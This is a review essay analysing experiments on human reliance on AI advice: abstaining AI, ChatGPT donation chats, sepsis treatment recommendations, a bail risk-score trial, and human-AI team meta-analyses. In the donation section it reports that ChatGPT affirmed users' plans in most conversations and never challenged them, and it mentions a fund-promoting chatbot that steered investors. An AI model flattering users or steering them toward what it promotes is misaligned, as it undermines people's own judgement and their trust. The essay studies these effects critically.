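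The benefit would also be smaller in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of an AI's suggestions are flawed. If one suggestion in 20 were flawed and students behaved as they did in the experiment, writing 100 reasons would prevent them from accepting about one bad suggestion. That might be worthwhile for a thesis or a medical decision, but probably not for punctuation in an email. The experiment didn't measure whether the revised proposals were better.

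### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

An AI could also decline to advise when it is likely to be wrong, so people would have fewer bad suggestions to judge. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether occasionally declining changes how people respond to the advice they do get, in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

In the experiment, 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to sixth. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

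The effect of sometimes withholding the AI's advice depended on how financially skilled people thought they were. Among the 115 people who rated their skills highest, those whose AI sometimes gave no advice accepted 53.3% of its recommendations, compared with 38.2% for those who always got advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all participants, the two differences roughly cancelled out.

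The advice was always correct, so the experiment can test whether silence reduces underreliance but not whether it helps people reject wrong advice. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of underreliance here. Each decision had two good options, and if a person had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other, so refusing to switch in those cases wasn't a mistake. When the self-rated experts' first answers were wrong, they seemed more willing to accept corrections from the sometimes silent AI, but this result falls just short of statistical significance.

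Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement, because they keep having to compare it with the AI's. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose.

Exclusions may also have affected the comparison. The researchers recruited 600 people and dropped those who failed checks, including one on whether they understood their group's instructions. This left 213 people with constant advice and 242 with the sometimes silent AI. If the groups started out about equal, the constant-advice group lost considerably more people, and those who remained may have differed from the other group.

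The AI in this experiment also withheld advice at random, whereas a real system would try to withhold its mistakes. Even that might help less than one would expect. In the earlier example with 100 cases, suppose the AI stays silent in five of the ten cases where only the person is right, but also in four of the 30 where only the AI is right. If the person treats the remaining advice as before, the score is

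$$60+0.6\times 26-0.4\times 5=73.6$$

This is slightly below the original 74, although the AI withheld half of its harmful corrections and only about an eighth of its helpful ones. The person was already rejecting most of the harmful corrections, so withholding them saved only two answers, while withholding the helpful ones lost 2.4. For withholding corrections to improve the result in this example, the AI would have to identify its mistakes more accurately, or people would have to accept more of the good advice that remained.

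## AI advisers compared with human advisers

In the fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues also gave some investors a human adviser with a financial incentive. These advisers steered investors towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot did. The chatbot may have made better arguments, or investors may have taken the same arguments more seriously because they came from an AI. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because both the adviser and the advice varied.

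In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human advisers on a decision with no right answer. People rated the AI far more highly, but their decisions hardly differed whichever adviser they had.

### A donation discussed with ChatGPT, a stranger or nobody

Participants were in a lottery for £97 and had to decide how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers promised to pay out the prize according to the winner's split. They randomly assigned people to discuss the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide without advice. The final sample of 572 included 423 decision-makers and 149 human advisers. ChatGPT and the human advisers got nearly the same instructions,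 which didn't tell them to recommend any particular amount.

Afterwards, people rated their adviser. Higher numbers mean stronger agreement, and the first three rows use a seven-point scale.

| Rating | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5.82 | 4.45 |
| Trustworthy | 5.64 | 4.35 |
| Agreed with my plan and reassured me | 5.68 | 4.81 |
| Convincing | 5.01 | 3.45 |
| Changed my mind | 2.92 | 2.43 |
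| Tried to manipulate me | 1.41 | 1.58 |

The gaps for rationality, trustworthiness and convincingness are each nearly one standard deviation, which is very large for this kind of study. The gap for changing people's minds is much smaller, and the gap for manipulation could be due to chance. The rationality questions were about what people had *expected* of the algorithm's or the human's judgement, so they may partly measure ChatGPT's reputation.

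The paper's title says that people "prefer" AI advice, but nobody in the experiment chose between advisers. Each person rated the one they got.

The human advisers also set a low standard for comparison. They were strangers recruited online, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. It suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for the human advisers. A well-informed friend might have received much better ratings than these strangers did.

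ChatGPT also affirmed users' plans more often than human advisers did (in 87% of conversations, compared with 47%), and it never openly challenged a plan. In both groups, people who felt their adviser agreed with them were less likely to think the adviser was manipulating them.

Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, although the researchers had told everyone that the study involved no deception. Leaving out the doubters didn't change the main results. But people formed this belief during or after the chat, so excluding the doubters undoes the random assignment. People with unusually articulate advisers, for example, may have been the most likely to suspect an AI.

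### How small an effect the experiment could detect

| Group | People | Average donation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 144 | £25.80 (£21.90 to £29.70) |
| Human adviser | 150 | £28.30 (£24.50 to £32.20) |
| No advice | 129 | £30.40 (£26.20 to £34.50) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the title concludes that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour". That is too strong. Donations varied a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of about £24. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For ChatGPT against no advice, that is

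$$2.8\times 24\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{144}+\frac{1}{129}}\approx 8$$

So the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about £8, more than a quarter of what people gave without advice.

Measured donations were £4.60, or 15%, lower with ChatGPT than in the control group. The 95% range for this difference runs from £10.30 lower to £1.10 higher, so the data are compatible with ChatGPT cutting donations by a third. If the true reduction were £4.60, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 36% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 420 people per group.

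The direction matters because the researchers worried that a flattering adviser might supply excuses for keeping the money. They pointed out that even small shifts could add up across the huge number of people who use chatbots, but their experiment was too small to detect a small shift.

Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 2.4 times as likely if ChatGPT had no effect as if it had one. Someone who started with even odds should then put the chance of no effect at about 70%, which is far from conclusive. The alternative hypothesis also assumed a 50% chance that the effect was larger than about £17 in either direction, so the result is only weak evidence against an effect of £4.

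The comparison between ChatGPT and human advisers is more precise because everyone who got advice had named an amount before the chat, and these first amounts predicted the final ones very well. Adjusting for them cuts the margin of error on the difference between the two kinds of adviser from about £5.50 to £3, and the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect from about £8 to a little over £4. The difference was still not statistically significant.

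### A first preference that only advised people stated

People in the control group made only a final decision, while people in both advised groups first stated a non-binding preference. Comparing the advised groups with the control group therefore measures the combined effect of stating a preference and having a chat.

As in other before-and-after designs, people may stick to their first answer, which would make the advice seem to have less effect. The question may also change donations by itself, for instance by making people think about the money for longer. If the question lowered the average donation by £2, the chat with ChatGPT would account for only £2.60 of the £4.60 difference, whereas if the question raised the average by £2, the chat would have lowered it by £6.60.

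The problem doesn't affect the comparison between ChatGPT and human advisers, since both groups stated a preference before getting advice. To fix the comparison with no advice, the researchers could have asked the control group for a preference too, and then for a final decision a few minutes later. Asking only a random half of each group for an initial preference would have been even better, because it would also have measured the effect of asking.

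### Two advisers who suggested the same amount

ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average when it named an amount, and human advisers suggested £35.90 when they did. People who received such similar suggestions would probably donate similar amounts even if they took the advice seriously. The similar donations are therefore poor evidence that people ignored the advice.

The suggestions were also fairly close to what people gave without advice. As a rough guide, if everyone in the ChatGPT group had given exactly £36.70, their average would have been about £6 above the control group's, too small a difference for the experiment to detect reliably. Their actual average was below the control group's. If that shortfall is real, following the suggested amounts can't explain it, and the reassurance is a more likely cause.

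When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving little more than a third of that. Maier and colleagues think the model was accommodating the user's point of view, and conclude that a model's answers to isolated questions are a poor guide to the advice it gives. An adviser that argued for £97 would have been a much stronger test of whether AI advice can change donations. The chatbot in the fund experiment had something to promote, which may be why its effect was so large.

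### Changing the label without changing the advice

To find out whether people respond to the source or the content of advice, researchers can show everyone the same advice and randomise whether the label names a person or an AI, or keep the label the same and randomise the advice. The kitchen experiment used the second design, hiding the source of its tips. Maier and colleagues changed the label and the content together, so the higher ratings for ChatGPT could come from either.

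*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who argued for the opposite view. A language model wrote all the replies, and the only difference was that the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI was harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing.

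In a conversation, though, a label can also change the content, because the model will write different replies if people raise fewer objections. The label still caused the difference in persuasion, but part of its effect may have come through the model's replies.

Researchers also need to check whether people notice the label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German experiment in which about 42% of those who read a nutrition text labelled as AI-written said that the text had mentioned a source. If a label lowers ratings by one point only among people who notice it, and 42% do, the average falls by 0.42 points.

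### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, researchers usually measure influence by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}$$

Suppose someone estimates that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears an adviser say 200, and settles on 140. They changed their estimate by 40, out of a gap of 100 between their first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 40/100, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the adviser's.

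The measure is undefined when the advice equals the person's first answer, because the denominator is then zero, even though such advice may have made the person more confident. When the advice is close to the first answer, the weight can be very large. If the adviser says 102 and the person moves from 100 to 110, perhaps after noticing another layer of sweets, the weight is 5. A few values like that can dominate an average, so researchers usually cap the weight at 1. Vodrahalli and colleagues capped it at 5, to allow for people who end up more certain than the advice.

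An average weight also doesn't show how each person responded. The average is 0.4 if ten people each move 40% of the way towards the advice, or if four adopt it outright and six ignore it. In the second case, whether the advice comes from an AI or a human may affect only who adopts it.

Vodrahalli and colleagues found roughly this when they labelled the same advice as coming from either a human or an AI. They counted a response as changed if a person moved the answer slider by at least 3.5% of its width.

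| Task | Expected to do better | Changed, human label | Changed, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Recognising cities | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Guessing incomes | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Spotting sarcasm | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |

Participants changed their answers about six percentage points more often when the advice was labelled as coming from the source they expected to be better at the task. For paintings, the same advice raised accuracy by 11.8 points when labelled as AI and 7.1 points when labelled as human. Among answers that changed, the size of the change did not differ significantly between the labels. The researchers concluded that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much, and that the source affects only the first decision.

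The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker because people who moved after seeing one label aren't necessarily comparable with those who moved after seeing the other. For example, the AI label could have led some half-convinced people to move slightly, lowering the average among those who moved, even if it made others move further.

The role of expectations is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers didn't randomise them. When they told people that the advice about paintings was 65% accurate instead of 80%, the link between expectations and moving disappeared, and at 95% it reversed. In a separate test, 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion changed about 30% of their answers with either label, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of six percentage points.

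### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Older research found evidence of both algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine instead of a person, and algorithm appreciation, a tendency to give the machine's advice more weight. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes studies in which people strongly preferred human experts, especially for health. In an experiment covered in Money Management's *Do consumers trust AI generated advice*, investors responded less to the same stock forecast when told that the analyst had used AI. But Vodrahalli and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied more on automated advice than on advice from their peers. Preferences depend on who the human adviser is and on the type of problem. MIT Sloan describes experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser to an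 equally competent AI, except when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing.

### Investors who preferred people but followed AI equally

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested whether a preference for human or AI advisers predicts how people use advice. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) describes their three experiments, which involved more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made investments with real money at stake. For each one, they chose an amount, saw a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then revise the amount.

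In all three experiments, people changed their judgements about as much in response to the AI's advice as to the human's. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons largely unrelated to whether a particular recommendation looks sensible.

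This null result is probably more reliable than the one for donations. A poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two experiments, apparently an earlier stage of the same work, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and the other with 578 people over 26. Many rounds measure how each person treats advice much better than a single donation does. If half the people in each experiment had each kind of adviser, the smaller experiment could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, and the larger one about a quarter. The experiments could still have missed a slight preference for human advice.

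The two sets of experiments appear to disagree about which adviser people prefer because they measured different things. Musso and Kappes asked people to choose an adviser before seeing any advice, when they had only a general impression of AI. Maier and colleagues asked for ratings after a conversation in which ChatGPT had been far more informative than the stranger. The same person could choose a human adviser beforehand and still rate the AI more highly afterwards.

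These results may not carry over to every financial decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me (2025)*, a field experiment with a large European savings bank, customers followed investment advice more closely when a human banker had the final say than when it came from an AI alone. The banker's involvement didn't make the advice worse. Customers may value having a professional responsible for the recommendation, and an anonymous adviser in an online game can't offer that.

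Random assignment also removes the choice of adviser, which is probably where a dislike of AI matters most. Musso and Kappes gave an AI adviser to people who would have chosen a human, and found that it influenced them despite their scepticism. Outside an experiment, many of those people might never have opened the chatbot. A trial could let a random half of participants choose their adviser, to measure how strongly preferences affect whom people consult, and assign advisers to the rest, to measure how much the advice influences them.

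## Advice to doctors and judges

Investors in the fund experiment picked one of two funds, and the fees determined which was better. Professional decisions are often harder to evaluate. A doctor may accept half of a recommendation and change the other half, and a judge who demands bail never finds out what the person would have done if released without it. Two randomised trials, one on treating sepsis and one on bail, faced these problems.

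### Three kinds of advice on sepsis

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can starve vital organs of blood. Every few hours, doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians AI advice on these decisions. Most of them (78%) called themselves experts in treating sepsis.

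The AI looks up 100 records of earlier patients who resembled the current one, sorts them by treatment, and favours the treatment with the lowest death rate. With twelve possible treatments, there are only about eight patients per treatment on average. The treatments were also not assigned at random, so patients who got gentle treatment may have survived because they were less ill.

When the researchers checked the AI against the records of 6,928 other patients, its choices looked better overall than those of the original doctors, but that advantage seemed to disappear in several types of complicated case. The experiment used only complicated cases, because guidelines already cover the simple ones and doctors want help with the rest.

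The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one kind of advice:

- Recommended Treatment: the one treatment with the lowest death rate.
- Options to Consider: two or three treatments with low death rates.
- Options to Avoid: one to three treatments with the highest death rates.

They expected the two lists to protect doctors from bad advice by leaving them more to work out for themselves.

Each doctor chose treatments for four patients, drawn at random from a set of six, and could then do the same for the other two. The patient descriptions came from real hospital records. Doctors received AI advice on every case except one, chosen at random for each doctor, and these 225 exceptions show how they performed without it.

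Each case offered 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five experienced specialists, who hadn't seen the AI's advice, rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if it chose a treatment with the highest rating for that patient. Each patient had between one and four such treatments. The specialists' ratings differed by more than three points on 28 of the 88 treatments, which they then had to discuss. In some cases the highest-rated treatment scored only 5.

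### Better than the AI, but perhaps no better than without it

| Advice | Optimal decisions | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. The single recommendation came closest, with a p-value of 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, it did significantly better than Options to Avoid.

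That last result is less secure than it looks. The preregistered analysis used the full seven-point ratings and gives a p-value of 0.049 for the difference between the two kinds of advice. In the main text, the researchers replaced it with an analysis of the share of optimal decisions, which is easier to interpret, and the p-value there is 0.002.

The right-hand column comes from a simulation. For each case, the researchers took the decisions of unadvised doctors that agreed with the advice and calculated how often those were optimal. For the single recommendation, this is how often the AI recommended an optimal treatment, apparently in two of the six cases. For Options to Avoid, choosing anything that isn't on the list counts as following the advice, so the simulated doctors mostly do what they would have done anyway.

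The simulation showed that most of the AI's recommendations weren't optimal. Without it, the 56% might look like a modest benefit from a reasonably good AI. Doctors who saw the recommendations beat the AI by 24.5 percentage points. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, by contrast, members of the public did much worse than the AI they were using.

Sivaraman and colleagues write that doctors "overcame" poor advice, but doctors who had no advice also beat the AI, by 15.3 points. Only the remaining 9.2 points of the advised doctors' lead could come from combining their judgement with the AI's, and a difference of that size could be due to chance.

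### Compliance when advice has two parts

Each treatment had a fluid part and a vasopressor part, so the researchers arranged the options on a grid with one part on each axis. They called a decision "mentioned" if the AI had listed exactly that treatment, and "adjacent" if it matched a listed treatment on one part and was one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommends no fluid and one vasopressor, a doctor who gives no fluid and several vasopressors has made an adjacent choice. A yes-or-no measure of compliance would count that choice as rejecting the advice.

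The table compares advised doctors with unadvised ones, whose choices sometimes matched what the AI would have listed.

| Choice | No advice | Recommended Treatment | No advice | Options to Consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 8.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 38.5% |
| Adjacent | 33.3% | 33.2% | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Other | 58.7% | 40.0% | 37.3% | 25.4% |

(The "no advice" figures differ because each column measures distance from a different list.)

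Excess compliance with the single recommendation was 18.8 percentage points. When the recommendation was good, the share of adjacent choices (those one step away from it) fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, presumably because doctors who would have made those choices adopted the recommendation itself. When it was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, so adjacent choices look unaffected when good and poor advice are combined. The rise isn't statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two shifts is.

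The researchers call the advice an indirect influence when it changes a doctor's decision but the doctor doesn't adopt it. One case described a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia whose blood pressure was falling despite a vasopressor. Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation were 18 percentage points more likely to add another vasopressor and avoid fluids, which was close to the recommendation but not the same. Across the cases, doctors tended to accept the fluid part of the advice and adjust the vasopressor part.

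Doctors moved towards the Options to Consider about as much when the options were poor as when they were good. Options to Avoid had little effect, mainly because few doctors would have chosen those treatments anyway. But when that list wrongly included a good treatment, the share of doctors choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Many doctors disliked this kind of advice, and 23 wrote that they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

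Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that doctors improved weak AI recommendations by adjusting them. When the recommendation was poor, the odds that an adjacent choice on the grid was optimal were 48 times the odds for a choice further away. This estimate comes from about four cases. If the best treatment for a patient is next to the AI's recommendation, every doctor who chooses it will be right, whether or not they were adjusting the AI's advice. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data.

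One suggested explanation is that disagreement with the AI made doctors reconsider the patient. Seven doctors wrote comments to that effect, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". If so, the content of the advice may hardly matter. A group shown a randomly chosen but plausible treatment would have tested this. If that group's decisions had improved as much, the benefit would have come from reconsidering the patient.

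### A risk score for bail hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner (called a "judge" in most of the research) decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is only a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple points formula meant to help with this decision. It uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

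Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of such a tool in real courts. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge got a printout with the tool's scores and recommendation only for even-numbered cases. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The most detailed analyses use its first year and count only each person's first case, which leaves 948 cases with the tool and 943 without.

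The judge chose a signature bond in exactly 705 cases in each group, so at first sight the tool did nothing. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the decisions with what the tool recommended:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge set cash bail, without the tool | Judge set cash bail, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
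| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |

The tool seems to have made the judge a little more lenient with some people and harsher with others, and the two changes cancelled out. Overall, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations 75.5% of the time with the tool and 69.9% of the time without it. Excess compliance was therefore 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points.

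Raw compliance was nearly three times as high in this trial as among the doctors given a single recommendation, but excess compliance was less than a third as high. A judge with two options will agree with a formula by accident much more often than a doctor with 15.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise the results for all 30 months. Judges' decisions again shifted modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, for example, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of people were arrested again when the judge had the tool, compared with 27% when the judge didn't. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

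### Outcomes that nobody can see

Those final results count new arrests among everyone, whatever the judge decided, so no outcomes are missing. But they can't show whether the judge's decisions got better, because a judge could reduce arrests by setting unaffordable bail for everyone.

Ben-Michael and colleagues assess the decisions by asking what each person would have done on a signature bond. The judge can then make two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who is arrested again, or demanding bail from someone who would not have been. Only the first can be observed, because nobody sees how a person required to post bail would have behaved without it.

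Random assignment gets around part of this problem. Because chance decided which cases came with the tool, the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. Each group's share is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{would stay out of trouble}=\text{released and no new arrest}+\text{unnecessary bail}$$

The first part was 52.4% without the tool and 53.1% with it. Suppose that 70% of people would have stayed out of trouble. Then unnecessary bail was 17.6% without the tool and 16.9% with it. If the true share was 65%, the figures are 12.6% and 11.9%. Nobody knows which pair is right, but the tool reduces unnecessary bail by 0.7 points in both. (The 2025 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* prints this step with a sign reversed, although the theorem that follows is correct.)

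The table applies the same reasoning to all four combinations, using the first year's counts.

| Decision and outcome on a signature bond | Judge alone | Judge with tool | Effect of the tool (points) | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 | Range only |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 | Range only |
| Bail, would have had a new arrest | Range only | Range only | +1.1 | Range only |
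| Bail, would have had no new arrest | Range only | Range only | −0.7 | Range only |

The two kinds of mistake together fell by about 1.7 points, which is not statistically significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the tool didn't improve the judge's decisions, and call their estimates relatively precise. But the margin of error based on these counts is about seven points either way, because one group may by chance contain more people who would be arrested again. The researchers also adjust for people's characteristics, which may narrow the margin somewhat, but the first year's data still can't rule out a useful improvement or a noticeable harm.

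### Judge against tool

The trial had no group in which the tool made the decision, but the researchers know what it would have recommended in every case. The tool and the judge did equally well where they agreed, so any difference in performance comes from the cases where they disagreed. The outcome can be observed in only some of those cases.

In the 943 cases without the tool, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the tool would have recommended bail, and the records show which of them were arrested again. In another 89 cases, the judge demanded bail where the tool would have recommended a signature bond. The tool would have avoided 89 mistakes if none of these people would have been arrested again after release, and made 89 new ones if all of them would have been. Its best and worst cases are therefore 178 decisions apart, or 19 percentage points. The cases with the printout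 narrow this range because the judge released some similar people there.

Despite this uncertainty, the researchers found that following the tool alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The tool recommended bail in 36% of these cases, and the judge set it in 25%. The researchers found no significant difference in how often a signature bond would have led to a new arrest.

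Whether the tool is worse overall depends on how bad each mistake is. If $w$ is the harm of unnecessary bail relative to a release followed by a new arrest, then

$$\text{total harm}=\text{releases followed by a new arrest}+w\times\text{unnecessary bail}$$

The judge does better than the tool if $w$ is at least 1.78. Below that, the data are inconclusive, so the claim that the tool is less accurate is too strong if one considers the two mistakes equally bad. When the researchers counted only new violent crime, the judge did better if $w$ was at least 0.35.

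The same method works for any adviser whose recommendations researchers can compute afterwards, including one that didn't exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, and following its recommendations would also have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. But they gave the model only the information used in the risk scores. The judge also had a police account of the incident, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. A newer model with the full file might do much better, and researchers could test it on old cases without running another trial. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a trial of the same tool in Utah, uses generative AI to include the content of police accounts in its analysis.

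### Whether the "right" decision prevents anything

This scoring treats bail as correct for anyone who would otherwise have had a new arrest, even if the bail doesn't prevent it. Some people pay the bail and go home. In the first year, 53 of the 238 people who got cash bail from a judge without the tool had a new arrest anyway.

Imai and colleagues therefore divide people into those who would be arrested again whatever the judge decides, those who would not be arrested again either way, and those for whom the decision makes a difference. Their estimates suggest that the tool made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men. For this they have to assume that their data include everything relevant that the judge knew, which is doubtful because they hadn't seen the police accounts. Ben-Michael and colleagues don't need that assumption, but their simpler definition of a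 mistake ignores whether bail prevents new arrests.

Danser and colleagues estimate that bail makes a difference for only about 5% of people. If so, even a perfect forecast could have reduced crime very little by changing bail decisions. They also attribute the lack of effect to the tool's poor forecasts in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court dates missed them only slightly more often than people with low scores. Persuading judges to follow the tool more closely wouldn't fix either problem.

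### Written cases and real ones

The sepsis researchers avoided missing outcomes by having specialists rate every possible treatment, including those nobody chose. They could also give many doctors the same patients. But the score measures agreement with five specialists rather than patient survival. The doctors couldn't examine anyone, and 22 of them wrote that details such as a bedside assessment would help them decide. They typically spent less than two minutes on each case.

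Six cases are also very few. Hundreds of decisions about the same six patients provide a lot of evidence about those patients, but much less about the next complicated one. Improving that would require more cases rather than more doctors.

Researchers could count deaths in a trial with real patients, but the trial would have to be very large. If advice reduced the death rate from 20% to 19%, they would need about 25,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Patients also receive many treatments during a hospital stay, so it would be hard to tell which decision had affected the outcome.

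The judge in Dane County made real decisions about people who could lose their freedom, which no written case can reproduce. But the same judge handled cases with and without the printout, which risks carry-over between them. A judge who repeatedly sees the tool give weight to missed court dates may start giving them more weight in every case. If the tool raised agreement by eight points in the cases where the judge saw it and by two points in the others, the trial would measure an effect of only six points. Carry-over could also exaggerate the effect, for example if a judge used to the printout became more hesitant without it.

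Both analyses of the first year assume that the printout in one case didn't affect decisions in another. The researchers consider this more believable because they include only each person's first case, and Imai and colleagues report a check that supports the assumption. In a first case, the judge has no earlier score for that person to remember, but could still have learned from other cases how the tool works.

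The judge had also seen the tool before the trial began, because the county introduced it about a month before random assignment started (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). The cases without a printout therefore show how a judge decides after some experience of the tool, not how the court worked before the tool was introduced.

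The sepsis experiment has a milder version of this problem, because a doctor could see an unadvised case after several advised ones. The order was random, so the researchers could check for carry-over by comparing unadvised decisions that came first with those that came later.

In a court, researchers could randomise judges instead of cases, so that some judges never see the tool. That would need many judges, and a county may have only a few. Alternating weeks with and without the tool would reduce the mixing, but a judge could still remember the tool from the week before. An easier check would use Dane County's existing records. If the judge was learning from the tool, decisions in the cases without a printout should have moved closer to its recommendations over the 30 months.

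## Taking advice compared with combining judgements

The analysis of the bail trial compared the judge with the tool alone, as well as the judge with and without the tool's advice. Most trials of AI advice only compare people with and without the advice. That is enough if legal or ethical reasons rule out letting an AI decide alone. Otherwise, an organisation could also leave the task to the AI, or have people and the AI answer separately and combine their answers by a fixed rule. Advice can improve people's performance and still produce worse results than either alternative.

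*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI advice, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but leaving the final decision to them was still four points less accurate than using the AI alone. In the same experiment, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice from an AI that was again right 73% of the time, so people with advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

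### Reviews of people, AI and the two together

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences in performance in standard deviations of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

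The second result differed by task. People choosing among fixed options with AI help scored 0.27 below the better partner, while people creating something, such as a text or a picture, scored 0.19 above it. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that an AI can fill in the routine parts of a text while a person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between their answers.

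When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat the people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. The researchers think that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Part of the loss is probably also due to some people rarely changing their answers. Their scores stay close to what they would have got alone, so the better the AI is, the further they fall behind it.

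The "better of the two" is also a slightly unfair standard, because researchers pick the winner after seeing both scores. Suppose a person and an AI would each get 70% right in the long run, but each measured score has a standard error of five points. If the errors are independent, the higher score will average almost 73%, so a combination that also gets 70% right will seem to lose almost three points. Some of the experiments tested people on as few as 15 images, so the true average loss may be smaller than 0.23.

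Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The first figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. The second comes from only 54 experiments, against 451 for the first, because few researchers had tested the AI alone.

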